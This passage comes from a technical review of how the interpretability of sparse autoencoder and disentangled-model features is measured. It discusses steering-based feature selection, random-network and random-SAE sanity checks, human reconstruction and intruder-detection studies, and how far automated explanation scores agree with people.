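The association between interpretability and steering performance depended on sparsity. Among SAEs with about 50 active features, τ was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and 320 active features and to −0.22 at 520. Each group contained only 15 SAEs, and only the first result was statistically significant. Within each language model, the association was positive, ranging from 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Interpretability therefore helps somewhat in choosing an SAE for steering, at least among sparse ones,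 but it leaves most of the difference in steering performance unexplained.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features in each SAE were useless for steering. To find the useful ones, they amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in token confidence, which is the average of −log p over the k most likely next tokens. If the top two probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.05, this average rises from 1.04 to 1.55. Wang and colleagues describe a higher value as a flatter distribution, but in this example the distribution becomes sharper. The error doesn't affect which features they select, because selection depends only on the size of the change, not its sign.

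The table shows the average steering scores, out of a possible 2. The output score is the one that Arad and colleagues introduced.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new selection improved on the output score by about 41%, 37% and 13%, all below the paper's reported average of 52.52%. The method also divides the features into tiers, tests subsets for steering and keeps the best subset for each SAE. If the same tests supplied the final scores, some of the improvement would come from choosing the best of several noisy results.

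The paper reports that the association between interpretability and usefulness vanished after selection (τ = −0.069). But this figure relates interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved each SAE, not to how well the SAE steered afterwards. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable one's from 0.2 to 0.4. Both improve by 100%, so interpretability does not predict the improvement, yet the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. The original association could therefore persist after selection, even though interpretability does not predict which SAEs benefit most from it.

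### Random networks and random features

A useful score should fall when there is nothing meaningful to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and others, 2025) challenged the automated interpretability scores on this point by studying SAEs trained on language models with random weights.

Karvonen and colleagues responded by training TopK SAEs with 16,000 features on the fully trained Pythia-1B and on the same model before any training. SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR. Those from the untrained model did about as well as direct probing of the activations, or worse, which suggests that they had not captured abstract concepts.

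On automated interpretability, however, the trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the untrained model's. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Heap and others used a different scoring method, and that both sets of SAEs far outperformed a baseline that used the activations directly. Even so, the small gap makes this score weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. An untrained model's activations still depend on the words it receives, so some of its features may respond to particular words and be easy to describe.

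TPP was higher for the random model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy and the metrics are meant for comparing SAEs trained on the same model. The caution is reasonable, but a lower starting accuracy leaves less room for a loss, so it doesn't by itself explain the higher score. Probes that barely separate the classes might lose accuracy more easily.

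*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) randomises the SAE instead of the language model. Its three baselines keep either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. They scored slightly higher than the trained SAEs on causal editing, at 0.73 compared with 0.72.

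These comparisons are harder to dismiss because they compare SAEs on the same model, which is how Karvonen and colleagues say their metrics are meant to be used. The sparse probing results may be due to selection. An SAE has thousands of features, and the test picks the one that best separates the two classes, so even a set of random directions may include a fairly good one. Random codes get high MCC scores for a similar reason.

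Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. This can happen when an SAE's features mix the true ones but still combine to give a good reconstruction, as encoder B's do with size and brightness. The researchers propose that future evaluations report scores for their random baselines beside those of the trained SAE, so that readers can see how much of a score depends on what the SAE learned.

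## Whether people understand the features that score well

Formulas and language models produced most of the scores in the previous sections. To find out whether a high score means people can understand a feature, researchers have to test people. Few have done so, and most of their studies are small.

### Rebuilding a target by moving features

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people a matching task. The computer picks two codes and shows the participant what each decodes to. The participant adjusts the first code with sliders, one for each feature, until its result matches the second. The screen updates immediately and shows how closely the two agree. A question counts as complete at 90% agreement (75% for handwritten digits), and participants may skip it after 30 to 45 seconds of trying. People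 who know what each slider does should finish more often and with less effort.

Two of the datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, had known factors. Sinelines is a set of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. On each dataset, Ross and colleagues compared three models with five features each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose features are the factors themselves. They recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirty did this task (15 per dataset), and 60 did simpler viewing tasks. Each person worked with all three models.

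| Dataset | Model | D from DCI | MIG | Questions completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1 | 1 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1 | 1 | 83% | 4.0 |

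The models rank in the same order by completion rate as by both disentanglement scores. This is encouraging, but with three models per dataset it is a coarse test. The two VAEs have the same D, yet people found the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE almost as easy as the ground truth. Comments from people who thought aloud during the task suggest this is because the Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for the line's slope and height, while two sliders of the dSprites VAE each moved the shape diagonally. Even with perfectly disentangled features, people failed a quarter of the dSprites questions.

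The agreement also depends on which score is used. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) trained several models on simple shapes with five factors. All had nearly perfect β-VAE scores, but their traversals showed that usually only two of the five features had been learned well.

Another 105 people each worked with one model of handwritten digits, which have no known factors. With five features, they completed 38% of the questions for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE, 51% for InfoGAN (a GAN designed to learn disentangled features) and 62% for the β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between features. The best result, 73%, came from a β-TCVAE that was also trained on digit labels. Participants liked that one of its controls selected the digit, so the labels probably account for much of its advantage.

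These percentages understate the differences, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who rebuilt none of the seven digits. With ten features, they kept 88% of participants for the model with labels but only 42% for the autoencoder. If we count the excluded participants as completing nothing, the completion rate falls from 71% to about 62% for the model with labels and from 35% to about 15% for the autoencoder.

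### Looking at one feature at a time

In the simpler viewing tasks, participants saw an input and guessed whether one hidden feature had a low, medium or high value. The screen also showed either latent traversals of that feature or examples of inputs at each level. Neither version showed a clear difference between the models. On Sinelines, people who saw examples were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the ground truth, compared with 33% for random guessing.

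The autoencoder's examples varied so little that participants could match them without knowing what the feature meant, and several said they did this. Some true factors were also hard to judge from pictures. A rotation near 0° looks the same as one near 360°, and changing the frequency of a very shallow wave hardly changes the curve. A person can therefore do well on a meaningless feature and badly on one that tracks a single factor perfectly. This is a problem for the usual practice of judging traversals by eye.

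Interactive reconstruction has its own weakness, because a person can match the target without understanding the features. If the screen shows the straight-line distance between the current disc and the target, a person using encoder A can move the size slider until the distance stops falling, then do the same with brightness, and the discs match. The same procedure works in one pass for encoder B's sliders, u and v, because their directions are perpendicular. The person never has to notice that each of these sliders changes both size and brightness.

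Ross and colleagues saw participants fall back on this strategy when they could not make sense of the sliders. It was slow for the autoencoders, whose sliders interact. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) removed the distance display for this reason. They asked 138 people to rebuild faces using one to ten sliders, which controlled the main directions of variation in the image generator StyleGAN2. More sliders made the task harder and required more actions. Adding small preview images along each slider made people's movements more purposeful, but there was no evidence that it made them faster or more accurate. Some sliders remained hard to understand.

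The 2021 study's ranking of methods is now mainly of historical interest, since its models date from 2018 or earlier. Its task is still used, but to compare interfaces. *LatentGandr* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 15 students rebuilt pictures of wild animals with two interfaces, each with eight dimensions. Research on whether people understand individual features has mostly moved to image classifiers and SAEs, where the tasks test whether people understand what activates a feature rather than what the feature does.

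### A simulated observer

In a large experiment, Zimmermann and others (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit of an image classifier and nine that barely activated it. Participants then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The experiment cost about $12,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a program. It uses the activations of an image-recognition network to measure how visually similar each new image is to each of the nine strongly activating ones. It then picks the new image that most closely matches any one of them.

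The program agreed moderately with the human choices in the early layers of a 50-layer network, with an area under the curve (AUC) of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, which often respond to kinds of object rather than colours or textures. For example, the program would have trouble with a unit for musical instruments, because a drum and a flute look very different.

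A feature can also have high accuracy without representing one thing. Suppose a unit responds to cars and cats, and its nine images show five cars and four cats. A new picture of a cat closely matches one of the nine, so the program chooses correctly. Klindt and colleagues also use an index that averages the similarity between a unit's top five images. This index would be lower for the car and cat unit, because with three cars and two cats only four of the ten pairs match. But both scores would be high for encoder B's feature u, which also represents more than one thing, because its top images are all large, bright discs.

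Klindt and colleagues related accuracy to disentanglement using recordings of 159 neurons in a face-processing area of macaque monkeys. They grouped similar patterns of activity into clusters, which had higher simulated accuracy than single neurons and tended to score higher on DCI and MCC. Across neurons and clusters, accuracy was strongly related to each one's highest correlation with any feature of a well-disentangled β-VAE.

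That last quantity resembles one term of MCC but is not MCC. The true factors of the face photographs are unknown, so the β-VAE's features also served as the reference for DCI and MCC. The results therefore show that clusters match another network's features better than neurons do. Recording noise could explain part of this difference, because combining many neurons reduces noise, which would raise both the accuracy and the correlations.

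A simulated observer makes it practical to test thousands of features at many levels of difficulty. It can show that a feature's preferred images share something visible, but not that people would notice it or be able to name it. No one had tested people on these monkey neurons, and the early-layer results for colour photographs may not carry over to grey faces.

### Scoring with and without a written explanation

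Automated interpretability scores measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from an explanation written by another model. In simulation, the predicting model estimates how active the feature is on each token. In detection, it decides whether a text activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it decides whether a highlighted token does.

A low score can mean that the feature is hard to understand or that the explanation is bad. A high score can also be misleading. EleutherAI, a research organisation, notes in a blog post that simulation favours explanations that are too broad. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a description that leaves out the contexts can still get a high correlation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, tested four explanation-based metrics on two language models and concluded that the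 scores depend on how researchers set up the test, so they do not reliably reflect stable properties of the features.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, even if they can't say what the feature means. In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five short texts. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and one, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

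Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs on a small language model, SmolLM2. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the intruder, they recognised it on about 55% of all questions. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. The scores for individual features are rough because they answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature. With 15 questions, the standard error is about 12 percentage points.

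Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, ranked the features much as the authors did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported 0.85 on 56 features in an earlier version. The two authors agreed closely on a smaller set (r = 0.87), but both are experts on SAEs, so their accuracy may not be typical. The next table shows how well other automated scores correlate with the human results.

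| Automated score | Uses a written explanation | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Example embedding, after fine-tuning | No | 0.78 |
| Example embedding, before fine-tuning | No | 0.42 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Example embedding checks whether the embeddings of a feature's activating texts are closer to each other than to those of other texts. It takes little compute. But Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned it on features that had scored well on fuzzing and detection, so explanations still influence it indirectly.

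Fuzzing matches the human results as well as the two best explanation-free scores do, so better agreement with people is not a reason to drop the explanation. But dropping it removes several choices that can change a score, such as the prompt and the number of examples. It also avoids penalising features that people recognise but cannot put into words. One participant in Ross and colleagues' study could tell what some sliders did but felt that "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

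Intruder detection is also a fairly easy test, because the intruder is usually unrelated to the other texts. The absorbed mammal feature, for example, responds to every mammal except pigs. A judge who sees four texts about dogs, cats and horses will easily spot an intruder about tax law. The judge would discover that the feature misses pigs only if the intruder were about pigs.

### Other human studies from 2025 and 2026

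Several recent papers include a small human check of an automated score. Jin and colleagues had three people repeat their explanation test on 30 features. The people's predictions matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. A match rate can be high simply because most texts do not activate a feature and both the people and the model predict no activation. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two SAE researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features without seeing the automated scores. Their pass or fail decisions agreed with the automated ones on 38 and 37 of the 40 features. This is weaker evidence of understanding, because finding an explanation plausible is easier than using it to predict something.

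In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted explanation scoring to images by having a model caption each square of a 4 × 4 grid. A language model then explained a feature from the captions and predicted its activation on other images. In a survey, people did the same from the images themselves. The language model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The survey covered only two features, one for branches and one for water, so it cannot show whether the score ranks features as people would.

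They also compared seven automated measures on 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset, and found that most hardly correlated with each other. The explanation score did not correlate with the monosemanticity score based on image similarity. This may be because their formula for the monosemanticity score divides by the number of image pairs and not by the total weight. A feature that activates on only two images in 1,000 then scores almost zero, even if the two are identical. In all nine combinations of image model and dataset, the monosemanticity score was lowest for the sparsest SAE and highest for the densest, as we would expect from this formula.

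The studies disagree about whether automated scores overstate what people understand. In the survey, the language model did better than the average participant on both features (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water). *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a LessWrong post, reports that explanations by human experts scored lower than automated ones, although some of the automated ones were wrong or unreadable. However, Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly did better than the language model. The results may differ because Paulo and Belrose's task, finding an intruder, does not require anyone to write an explanation or estimate activations.

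Another option is to use existing human labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match SAE features to concepts that people have marked in images, then change those attributes and check how the features respond. Of the metrics they tested, only theirs reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. This method avoids a new user study, but it covers only concepts that someone has annotated.

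### Names, predictions and the number of features

None of the four measures shows whether people can name what a feature represents. Ross and colleagues let ten students label the sliders for handwritten digits. On average, only 20% could label any of the autoencoder's sliders, while everyone could label at least one slider of each of the two β-TCVAEs. Participants also agreed more on what to call the sliders of the model trained with digit labels. A disentanglement score does not reflect this, because it treats all known factors alike. A feature for the phase of a wave and a feature for the size of an object can both get a perfect D, though most people will find the second much easier to recognise and describe.

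Understanding a feature should also let people predict how it will respond to new inputs. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this with newly generated texts that ought to activate a feature. Eight features had explanation scores above 0.9 but did not activate on any of their new texts. The way the texts began may explain this for three of them. The other five show how someone could read a convincing description and still wrongly predict whether the feature will activate on a new text. Conversely, features with low explanation scores that reliably activated on new texts usually looked interpretable. Like explanation scores, the class selectivity index can be high for a feature that rarely activates.

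People can also keep only a limited number of features in mind. When Ross and colleagues increased the number of features in the best digit model from five to ten, the completion rate hardly changed, but the students' agreement that they understood the features fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. The researchers suggest that a code with 100 features may be impossible to understand as a whole unless people need to consider only a few at a time. The sparsity of SAEs could make this possible. However, the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend starts at 50 active features, and Dang and colleagues' participants already found ten sliders difficult.
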